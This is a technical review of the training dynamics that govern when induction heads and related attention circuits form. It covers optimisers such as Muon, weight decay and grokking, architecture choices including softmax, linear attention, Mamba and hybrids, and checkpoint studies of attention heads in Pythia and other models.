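In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) calculate how much Muon helps a model learn separate associations. They study a single $d\times d$ matrix that stores facts, where the $i$-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With large batches, one step of SGD stores about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ facts and one step of Muon about $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1.5$, that is roughly 10 facts for SGD and 10,000 for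 Muon, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Most of Muon's advantage comes early, and SGD later improves at a similar rate to Muon.

Muon also benefits from much larger batches than SGD does. In the same example, SGD stops improving at around 30 facts per batch and Muon at around a million. With Muon, larger batches might therefore keep speeding up the formation of induction heads beyond the limit of about 128 sequences that Aoyama and colleagues noted. However, Kim and colleagues' theory compares Muon with SGD, not Adam, and doesn't include attention.

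Gibson and colleagues described a race between induction heads and memorisation, and faster memorisation could even make induction heads lose. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that models trained with Muon start memorising corrupted data much earlier than models trained with two other optimisers. The paper's explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that models trained with Muon tend to memorise before they have fully learned the patterns.

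Muon may also matter less for attention patterns than for what the model does with the tokens it attends to. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The loss was 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and MLP matrices, 3.59 with Muon on only the value, output and MLP matrices, and 3.89 with Muon on only the query and key matrices. The query and key matrices set the attention pattern, which was the last part to form in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. So Muon could lower the loss considerably without making induction heads form much earlier.

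No published work appears to measure when induction heads form under Muon compared with AdamW. In the closest experiment, Kim and colleagues used Muon, AdamW and SGD to train two-layer transformers on a recall task that needs an induction head. They compared accuracy only at steps 128 and 1,024, which isn't enough to show when the heads formed or how suddenly. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) follows attention as it learns to pick out the right token, but it trains the mapping from tokens to outputs first and then freezes it. This fixes the order of learning in advance, so the analysis can't show which order Muon would produce by itself.

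A direct test of the optimiser's effect would need closely spaced checkpoints, a separately tuned learning rate for each optimiser, and a definition of "earlier" as either after fewer tokens or after less training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 paired tests with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when both had equal training time, because Muon's updates took longer to compute.

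## How learning rate and weight decay set the timing of sudden learning

With any optimiser, developers must set a learning rate and, usually, a weight decay, which determines how fast the weights shrink during training. These two settings strongly affect the timing of grokking, where a network fits its training examples and then, often thousands of steps later, suddenly starts to get new examples right. Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022. On a graph, the delay looks like the plateau before an induction head forms, but during that plateau the training loss is stuck too. In grokking, the network has already solved the training examples, so the training loss does little to change its weights.

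### Grokking on modular addition

Most experiments use addition modulo a prime number. Modulo 97, for instance, 60 + 50 gives 13, the remainder when 110 is divided by 97. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy passed 99% after about 840 steps on the training pairs and after 1,840 on the other pairs. In between, the network replaced a memorised table with a general method that represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and needs smaller weights than the table.

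Besides following the gradient, AdamW subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from each weight $\theta$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. If the weight no longer affects the training loss, only the subtraction is left:

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_0\approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,\theta_0$$

The weight therefore falls to 37% of its starting size in $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. This timescale, the weight-decay clock, is 1,000 steps for $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$. Shrinking from size $a$ to size $b$ takes $\ln(a/b)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Once a network has memorised its examples, many of its weights behave roughly like this one, and weight decay gradually favours any solution that fits the same examples with smaller weights.

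### How well the clock predicts the delay

Truong and colleagues varied the weight decay at a learning rate of 0.001, with ten runs per value. The last two columns compare the delay between memorising and generalising with the time that free shrinkage would take, given the weight sizes they measured before and after:

| Weight decay | Clock, in steps | Runs that generalised | Average step | Delay | Delay from free shrinkage |
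|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | about 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 3,300 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | about 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | about 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | about 1,000 | 1,140 |
| 2.0 | 500 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 200 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

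The simple calculation is right to within about 25% for values between 0.1 and 1.0. It uses the size of the weights after the network has generalised, so it isn't a forecast. A version that uses only information available at the moment of memorisation had an average error of 35%.

The failures at the two ends of the table have different causes. With a decay of 0.01 or less, the runs lasted 15,000 steps, at most 15% of one clock period, which is too short to show that weak decay prevents grokking. At 2.0 and above, the weights shrink so fast that the network never reaches the large-weight memorised state that decay would normally move it out of.

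The effect of the learning rate fits the theory less well. Truong and colleagues report that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and a straight-line fit explains 92% of the variation. But when they cut the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time rose by a factor of about 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. They suggest that the size of the weights at memorisation also depends on the learning rate.

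Their results on modular multiplication are also a problem. The delay was 3.5 times as long as for addition. They attribute this to the larger weights needed for memorising, but those weights lengthen the predicted delay by only about a fifth. Something else about the task must matter, perhaps how hard the general solution is to find.

### Holding the size of the weights fixed

In a follow-up, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) in a small network without attention. With a weight decay of 3, the norm at the moment of generalisation was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time taken to generalise varied sevenfold.

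The network can generalise without its weights reaching a particular norm, even though the usual norm at the transition looks like a threshold. Researchers tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that usual value. The network generalised at every norm they tried, but much later at larger ones: after about 1,500 steps at 0.85 times the usual value, 4,100 at 1.00, 13,400 at 1.15 and 27,900 at 1.30. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened these times by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

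With a limit of 20,000 steps, all the runs at 1.30 would have counted as failures, and the group's earlier report had concluded that a large norm prevents grokking. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because the norm drifted back when training continued normally.

The result is much weaker in models that normalise their activations between layers, as most language models do. In a one-layer attention model with normalisation, the total norm at the transition varied, and only the norm of the output matrix stayed constant. Holding any one group of weights fixed changed the timing by a factor of about two at most. Truong and colleagues also list earlier results that don't fit a simple account based on the norm. For instance, Golechha reported grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was growing. The weight norm is therefore unlikely to be a good general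 predictor of when circuits form in language models.

### Whether a delay means the network learned new features

A network could grok without learning anything new during the delay if the delay is only the time old weights take to shrink. Kim (2026) proves in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* that this can happen in linear models, whose features are fixed from the start. Some directions in weight space affect predictions on new data but not on the training data. Fitting the training data doesn't change the weights in these directions, so they keep their random initial values until weight decay removes them. Training error therefore falls quickly, while error on new data falls only as weight decay shrinks these weights.

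Kim also shows that the period depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. With momentum $\beta$, adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss gives a period of about $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, because momentum amplifies the penalty along with the gradient. Shrinking the weights directly, as AdamW does, gives $1/(\eta\lambda)$. In one example with $\beta=0.95$, the period was about 480 steps with the penalty and 10,000 with direct shrinking. The proof doesn't cover Adam's rescaling of the gradient, so it supports using $1/(\eta\lambda)$ for AdamW only indirectly.

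Two other theories give weight decay a more active role. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses a two-layer network whose output layer first memorises the examples using random features. If the error then fell to zero, the hidden layer would stop receiving a useful gradient. Weight decay keeps the output slightly wrong, and the remaining error carries label information back to the hidden layer. In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, the network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

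Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, calculate where this leftover error is. Suppose that $\Lambda$ measures how easily small weight changes can move the output along one component of the task. In a network with one hidden layer, the share of that component left unlearned after the initial fit is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the suitably scaled weight decay. With $\lambda=0.01$, the network leaves 2% of a component with $\Lambda=1$ unlearned, but half of one with $\Lambda=0.02$. The error is therefore largest where the current features are weakest, and it can make those features grow. This growth competes with the decay itself, which is why too much decay prevents generalisation.

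Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks and 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate ($\eta$) and weight decay ($\lambda$). In both sets, networks began to generalise after a time roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. But Kim's linear models show the same relationship without learning any features, and Pracher and colleagues accept that timing alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

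Measuring the features directly can show whether a network learns them while it groks. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues saw wave patterns sharpen between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had stopped improving during much of that time. Kim's own test on modular addition also suggests that features change. Across 27 combinations of settings, with one random seed, the delay followed the predicted scaling almost exactly. But the part of the weights that should have decayed at the predicted rate if the features had stayed fixed decayed several times more slowly. Networks seem to learn features while they grok this task, but a delay of the predicted length isn't evidence of this.

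### Induction heads on the same clock

Language models usually train with a much lower learning rate and weight decay than these small networks. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the clock is

$$\frac{1}{0.0003\times 0.1}\approx 33{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

Induction heads typically form within roughly the first thousand steps. In that time, weight decay shrinks a weight that has no effect on the loss by only 3%, and by less if the learning rate is still rising. For one clock period to last a thousand steps, the weight decay coefficient would have to be about 3.3.

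Weight decay is therefore unlikely to determine when induction heads form in pretraining. This is an inference from the rates, since the grokking experiments didn't measure induction heads, but other evidence supports it. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, call a weight decay of 0.1 a kind of default for pretraining. In models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, they found that varying the decay below 0.1 had little effect on the final loss. That would be surprising if induction heads needed weight decay, because a model without them predicts repeated text much worse.

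Induction heads also form by a different mechanism. An induction head lowers the training loss as soon as its parts begin to work together, so its gradient doesn't depend on errors that weight decay leaves behind. A model that sees most of its text only once also can't lower its loss much by memorising individual passages first.

The learning rate has a more direct effect. In the plateau equations, progress depends on the sum of the learning rate over all steps, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed. Howe's experiments on copying roughly agree. A gradual warm-up should also delay formation. If a circuit needs the equivalent of 500 steps at the full rate, and the rate rises linearly over the first 2,000 steps, the circuit forms at step $\sqrt{2\times500\times2{,}000}$, or about 1,400. This is only a rough guide for Adam.

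Weight decay could matter more for weaker circuits. In the two-part model of a plateau, give the target a strength $s$ and add decay to both parts:

$$u'=v(s-uv)-\lambda u,\qquad v'=u(s-uv)-\lambda v$$

When $u$ and $v$ are small and equal, weight decay lowers their growth rate from $s$ to $s-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, this makes the plateau 11% longer for a circuit of strength 1 and twice as long for a circuit of strength 0.2. A circuit weaker than 0.1 never forms. These numbers are for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient but not the decay, so the threshold would be different.

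The same effect can remove weak components from attention heads, because the query and key matrices multiply each other, as do the value and output matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) found in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products, so the heads used fewer independent directions. This can make language models worse, and setting the decay for attention layers separately helped. A head that matches many different tokens presumably needs many directions, so strong decay might limit how well an induction head works even if it barely affects when the head forms.

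Developers may also start using stronger weight decay. Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with a decay of 0.3 to 1.0 performed best after fine-tuning. At 1.0, the timescale in the example above shortens to 3,300 steps, which is still longer than induction heads take to form but short enough to affect many circuits that form later.

Even at the usual setting, a long run can last several clock periods. If a head stops being useful, weight decay shrinks its value and output matrices to 37% of their original size in one period, and their product to 14%. This could explain some of the later turnover that Xu found among induction heads in Pythia and OLMo models, though Xu didn't test weight decay as a cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows this shrinking.

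### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In small models, the ability to learn from context can disappear with more training, as it did in Gibson and colleagues' experiments with Markov chains. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same loss in 12-layer transformers, using the labelled-image task that Chan, Santoro and colleagues introduced in 2022. During training, each class of image always had the same label, so a model could either copy the label from an earlier example in the sequence or remember it. To test which the model did, Singh and colleagues gave the classes new labels that were valid only within one sequence.

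The models first learned to use the examples and later stopped, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had ended training after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, but most of the 2023 runs continued for 50 million steps. Deeper models still lost the ability. Wider ones lost it more slowly, possibly because their residual streams had more room for the two strategies.

This is the reverse of grokking, because memorisation replaces a general method. A penalty on squared weights stopped the fading, at least for the length of the runs. This suggests that copying from context needs smaller weights than remembering all the labels. When the penalty was too strong, the fading returned. The ability also appeared in runs with no penalty, which is further evidence that it doesn't need weight decay to form.

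Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning still faded when they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, but faded less when they applied it only to the MLPs or the image encoder. Their explanation is that MLPs probably store the remembered labels.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* finds that in-context learning fades in its one-layer model only when training includes a penalty on the attention weight. Once the model has memorised the data, little gradient is left to maintain attention, so the penalty shrinks it. This agrees with the results above that decay on attention alone doesn't protect in-context learning. The results conflict for training without any penalty, where the one-layer model keeps in-context learning but the 12-layer models lose it.

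Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve weight decay. Their two-layer model without MLPs memorised which label belonged to the image, but it still looked for that label in the sequence and copied it, so it didn't switch to pure memorisation. The second-layer heads that had served as induction heads hardly changed, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead.

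They checked this by replacing the second layer in earlier checkpoints with the second layer from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved almost as they had before the swap, including those from the period when the model relied on context. Someone tracking only whether the second-layer heads survived would have missed the change in what the circuit did.

The two strategies also help each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model plateaued for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from a model that had ended up remembering labels. So one circuit can speed up another by building a part that both need. An explanation of induction heads that includes only competition between circuits would get the timing wrong in such a case.

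In-context learning no longer faded when the example in the sequence was the same image as the one to be labelled, rather than another image of the same class. The same was true in 12-layer models. With exact matches, copying a label from the sequence is as accurate as recalling it from training, so switching to recall would not improve accuracy. Text repeats tokens exactly, which may be one reason induction on repeated tokens lasts in language models. Skills that depend on looser matches could be more likely to fade.

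## How architecture decides whether formation is abrupt

The data, the optimiser and the learning rate affect how fast the parts of an induction circuit form. A change to the architecture can make one of the parts unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues made such a change with what they call smeared keys. In each head $h$, they replaced the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

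$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Each head learns a mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. At 0, the key at "lamp" in the copper example is the key for "copper", so the head can attend from the second "copper" to "lamp" without an earlier layer. At one half, the head's query would match "lamp" and both occurrences of "copper" equally well, so a clean induction head needs a value close to 0.

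When Olsson and colleagues smeared the keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is better evidence of cause than a correlation between two training curves. It suggests that the need to get the previous token's identity into the keys delays in-context learning in ordinary training. Other steps also contribute to the abruptness. When Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect previous-token head, a plateau remained and loss then fell more sharply, because matching and copying still depended on each other.

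Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence from smearing as weak for large models. If induction heads were only one of several mechanisms behind in-context learning, smearing should make part of the improvement happen earlier and leave the rest at its usual time. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, though larger models may have other mechanisms as well.

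### Depth and competing circuits

Two layers with one head each are enough for an induction circuit, as in the model that Muşat and colleagues analysed. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in 2024 that with a single ordinary layer, the number of heads multiplied by their width and numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, whereas logarithmic growth is enough with two layers.

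Extra layers let the circuit form in more than one place. In the three-layer model of *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, three versions of the circuit compete, and the starting weights affect which one wins. A tiny change in those weights could switch the winner between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others. The boundary between the other two was blurred. Both use layer 1 to attend to the previous token, so they reinforce each other, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers for different functions.

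A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers. Many of these pairs share a head, so they may cooperate more than they compete. Several heads learning together can also make the loss curve smoother.

### Softmax and linear attention

With softmax, an untrained head averages over every position it can attend to, because its attention weights must add up to 1. With linear attention, the scores can all be close to zero, so that the head contributes almost nothing.

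Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculate what this difference means for the copying part of the circuit, the job of the previous-token head. Their model has one layer and one head, and must output, for every position in a random sequence, the token before it. They describe the attention pattern with two numbers, which physicists call order parameters:

$$G=c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}$$

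Here $L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones and $G^*$ is perfect attention to the previous token. A large $c_1$ means uniform attention and a large $c_G$ means copying. The theory finds the pattern that minimizes the total of the errors on $P$ training sequences and a penalty for large weights. The errors count for more as $P$ grows.

| Training sequences | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
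|---|---|---|
| 20 | Uniform | No contribution |
| 100 | Uniform | Uniform |
| about 300 | Jumps to copying | Copying begins to appear |
| 800 | Copying | Copying |

Two simple cost functions show the difference between a jump and a continuous transition. Let $m$ be the strength of a pattern, and let $r$ fall as the amount of data grows:

$$\text{continuous: }\ \tfrac r2m^2+\tfrac14m^4,\qquad \text{jump: }\ \tfrac r2m^2-m^4+\tfrac12m^6$$

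In the continuous case, the objective is lowest at $m=0$ until $r$ falls to zero. The minimum then moves away gradually, to $m=0.1$ at $r=-0.01$ and $m=0.5$ at $r=-0.25$. Near the transition the objective is almost flat, so $m$ fluctuates more, which could serve as a warning. In the discontinuous case, the objective at $r=1$ is $\tfrac12m^2(1-m^2)^2$, which is equally low at $m=0$ and $m=1$. Just below $r=1$, the lowest point jumps to slightly above $m=1$. But $m=0$ remains a local minimum, and nothing about it changes noticeably as the jump approaches.

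Softmax attention makes a jump of this kind. With linear attention, uniform attention appears continuously, and then copying replaces it. This second change can be fast but is smooth, which physicists call a crossover.

Networks trained with Adam followed the predicted curves closely, with two qualifications for linear attention. The formula predicts the first transition at about 23 sequences, but Lavie and colleagues place it near 100 in their experiments. They also trained several networks for each amount of data and kept only those that reached the best solution, which every softmax run did. The smooth curve therefore describes successful linear networks, and a single run might not follow it as closely.

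The theory describes the effect of the amount of data, not of training time. Each point on its curves is a separate network, trained to the end on a fixed set of sequences. Two networks trained on slightly different amounts of data can end up with completely different attention patterns, but the weights of a single network still pass through intermediate values during training. Lavie and colleagues' conclusion that copying under softmax gives no advance signal therefore doesn't contradict Howe, who followed individual training runs and saw the previous-token head strengthen well before the model could copy repeated text.

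Transformers with linear attention can also learn abruptly over training time, as the plateau theory predicts. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly in small transformers with either linear or softmax attention, though the plateau was longer with softmax.

Softmax also doesn't always make learning abrupt. In artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per batch fixed but used fewer, longer inputs. Learning went from smooth to abrupt without a change in architecture. Longer inputs also lengthened the plateau, but not when the model was given the right attention pattern.

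### Recurrent models with a built-in previous token

Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, compress the text into a fixed-size state that they update at each step, instead of attending to every earlier token. Many also have a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. A convolution of width 2 gives every position access to its predecessor, much as a smeared key does.

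Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on associative recall with 32 pairs per sequence. Mamba gave the right answer a probability of up to 90%, compared with 100% for a transformer. When they shortened Mamba's convolution from the usual width of 4, it still learned the task at width 2 but failed at width 1. The jump between widths 1 and 2 is a difference between trained models, not a sudden change during training.

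Arora and colleagues also traced where the information went by corrupting a key in the list and restoring its representation at one place at a time. The transformer moved the key's identity to the value beside it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task reasonably well, the first layer's convolution moved it to the next key instead. They still count this as induction, since the model first links key and value and then looks up the pair. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a minimal recall circuit for Mamba in which the convolution likewise pairs each token with the previous one.

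When a key and its value could be several tokens apart, the convolution was no longer essential. Mamba without convolutions gave the right answer a probability of 93% by forming a two-layer induction circuit like the transformer's. Models that kept their convolutions did better and still did the lookup in a single layer, so built-in access to neighbouring tokens can affect which circuit forms even when the task doesn't require that access.

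Few researchers have compared how these models learn over time. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) does so for one-layer models. Hyena, which uses long convolutions in place of attention, improved smoothly until it solved the recall task. The attention model's loss had a sudden bump like the one seen when induction heads form, but its accuracy hardly changed. One ordinary attention layer can't form the usual induction circuit, so a bump in the loss isn't enough to show that induction heads have formed.

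### Hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Several recent open models, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, are hybrids that combine many linear-attention or state-space layers with a few softmax layers. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how induction forms in hybrids. It trained recurrent hybrids and full-attention transformers on natural text at the same scale, and found that the hybrids learned earlier both to carry the previous token's identity forward and to match the query to it. Smeared keys had the same effect in Olsson and colleagues' models, so easier access to the previous token probably makes the circuit form earlier in general.

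These curves are less informative about abruptness. Each is an average over three runs, so a sudden change would look more gradual if it happened at different times in different runs. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* also measured the steps only in the layers that performed them at the end of training, so it would miss a circuit that formed in other layers and later moved.

A hybrid can also recall well without much of an induction circuit. The same paper reports a controlled experiment that varied how well the recurrent state retained information. With the strongest retention, recall was high, but the model carried forward little information about previous tokens. A developer who tested only recall could mistake the model's use of recurrent memory for an induction circuit.

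In finished hybrids, the softmax layers do most of the looking up:

- In RecurrentGemma and Jamba, retrieval accuracy fell to 0% when Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.
- In Zamba2-7B, Bick, Xing and Gu switched off the part of nine attention heads that gathers information at the last token. As they report in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), this cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at 70%.

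The linear layers also contribute to retrieval. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a list of pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. When they copied the output of one block of linear layers at the last token into a prompt that asked about a different key, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the original question in 97–99% of cases. The linear block had built the query, and the next softmax layer used it to find the entry.

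Removing that block from the 9-billion-parameter model left accuracy at 100%, because later softmax layers made up for the loss. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%. Studying only the small model would have led someone to overestimate how much the larger one depends on a single block. Zeng and colleagues also describe retrieval as emerging abruptly, but they mean that it appears at a particular layer as they keep more of the network. They didn't follow the models through training.

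Mixture-of-experts models keep attention unchanged but replace each MLP with many smaller ones, only a few of which process any given token. The theory of induction heads gives no reason to expect this to change how the heads form, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether it does. Xu found at least five induction heads in OLMoE at its first public checkpoint, which is too late to tell whether they had formed suddenly. Later in training, some of OLMoE's previous-token heads changed roles, which rarely happened in the two dense models. Attention sinks built up gradually in OLMoE but suddenly in the dense OLMo model.

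Another common change is multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a smaller shared vector. In one such model, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads in layer 12 and the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. The paper's hypothesis is that the shared vector makes it efficient to put the induction heads in one layer. The result doesn't show when the heads formed.

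### Which lessons apply to other circuits

Smeared keys and short convolutions help induction because the information it lacks is one token away. They should help much less with a circuit that has to connect distant tokens, such as one that detects a repeated name. The two-layer requirement is also specific to what induction computes. One layer is enough for a task that needs only one lookup, and a longer chain of lookups may need more than two.

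The effect of softmax should be more general. Any softmax head that must pick out a few tokens starts by averaging over all of them, and it can attend more to one token only by attending less to the others. The jump that Lavie and colleagues derive could therefore occur in other heads that select a single position, although the researchers tested only copying from the previous position. A head that needs a broad average starts with almost the right pattern, so it has no such obstacle. Hybrids rely on softmax layers for lookup, so the same reasoning probably applies there.

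Checkpoints that would allow a direct comparison already exist. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (another recurrent design) on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. In all three, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words and then those of increasingly long sequences. They tested words in separate sentences, where there is little to copy, so their result doesn't show whether induction also develops alike. But they released 73 checkpoints per run, covering 4,000 updates. For a transformer with their batch and context size, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form after about 780 updates.

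## Tests on other attention heads across training checkpoints

The most direct way to test whether the account of how induction heads form applies to other mechanisms is to measure other kinds of attention head at successive checkpoints. Researchers have done this for previous-token heads, heads behind several language tasks, heads that follow grammar, and attention sinks, which arise when a head puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever that token is.

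These comparisons need a standard for when two circuits match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which they can correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Development: they form at similar points in training.
- Position: they occupy similar layers, either by number or as a share of the model's depth.
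- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott holds that two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same. Trott reads earlier work as showing that induction heads in different models match in function, development, relation and relative position.

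### Previous-token heads

Trott studied how previous-token heads develop and where they are located in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each size. Trott ran each model on English stories at 16 checkpoints and measured every head's attention to the preceding token.

In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across the 36 models. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable. In the smallest model, it was usually layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and relative depth matched only loosely across sizes.

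Trott found that larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on when induction heads form. Expressed as a power law, Trott's estimate has an exponent of −0.18, with a 95% interval from about −0.28 to −0.08. This interval overlaps the one for induction heads, so the two results may be compatible, as size could have a small effect in both cases.

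Trott's exponent implies that attention starts to rise in the largest of the four models after a little over half as many updates as in the smallest. This difference is about the same as the gap between neighbouring checkpoints at this stage. Trott defines the start as the point where attention grows faster than a fixed threshold, and a curve with a higher peak can cross such a threshold sooner even if it begins to rise at the same time. Trott found similar results with other thresholds and definitions, but they may not remove this problem.

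Previous-token heads are an easy test of whether the explanation predicts other circuits, because they are part of the induction circuit and all these models learned from the same data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model uses what they copy.

### Heads behind simple tasks

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the distances between a model's representations of the word with people's judgements of how related the meanings are. Pythia's performance changed markedly at around 1,000 and 2,000 updates. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the modifier at about the same time, and removing the selected heads worsened performance.

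In these sentences the modifier always came right before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head could do the same job. When Rivière and Trott moved the modifier or changed its part of speech, the small model's heads no longer attended to it reliably, but several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still did. The larger model also kept improving long after 2,000 updates, and its representations eventually explained 52% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 15% for the small model. An early jump in a small model may therefore reveal little about how a larger one acquires the full skill.

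In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits made up of several kinds of head in Pythia models. They tested the models on four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

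The pronoun and verb tasks relied mostly on MLPs. For the other two tasks, Tigges and colleagues tracked four kinds of head:

| Head | What it does | When it formed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated sequence | Soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the right name to the output | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
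| Copy-suppression | Lowers an earlier word that the model already predicts strongly | In a similar range, at varying speeds |

This order fits the idea that some parts become useful only once others exist. A copy-suppression head has little to suppress until other heads copy. Name-mover heads depend on intermediate heads to steer their attention away from the wrong name. These intermediate heads use the output of induction heads or duplicate-detecting heads.

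*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows how quickly a suppression head can form. In a model with 160 million parameters, the head gave a repeated word 1% of its attention at update 2,000 and 85% at update 3,000. Its suppression of that word kept growing afterwards. A 410-million-parameter model showed a similar change. The paper picks the head from the finished model and traces it backwards, so it would miss any other head that suppressed repeated words earlier in training and then stopped.

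Successor heads don't obviously need induction heads, so the same argument can't explain why they form at about the same time. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, which would explain why they learn these skills at similar times. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. For indirect object identification, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned at a speed closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

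The heads in a circuit could change while the circuit's method stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Its main successor lost that role late in training, as another head took it up.

Tigges and colleagues checked whether the model still identified indirect objects in the same three stages: detecting the repeated name, signalling which name to avoid, and copying the other one. At each stage, they compared the effect of removing the expected heads with that of removing all heads that could contribute. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and more than 70% at the final stage. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

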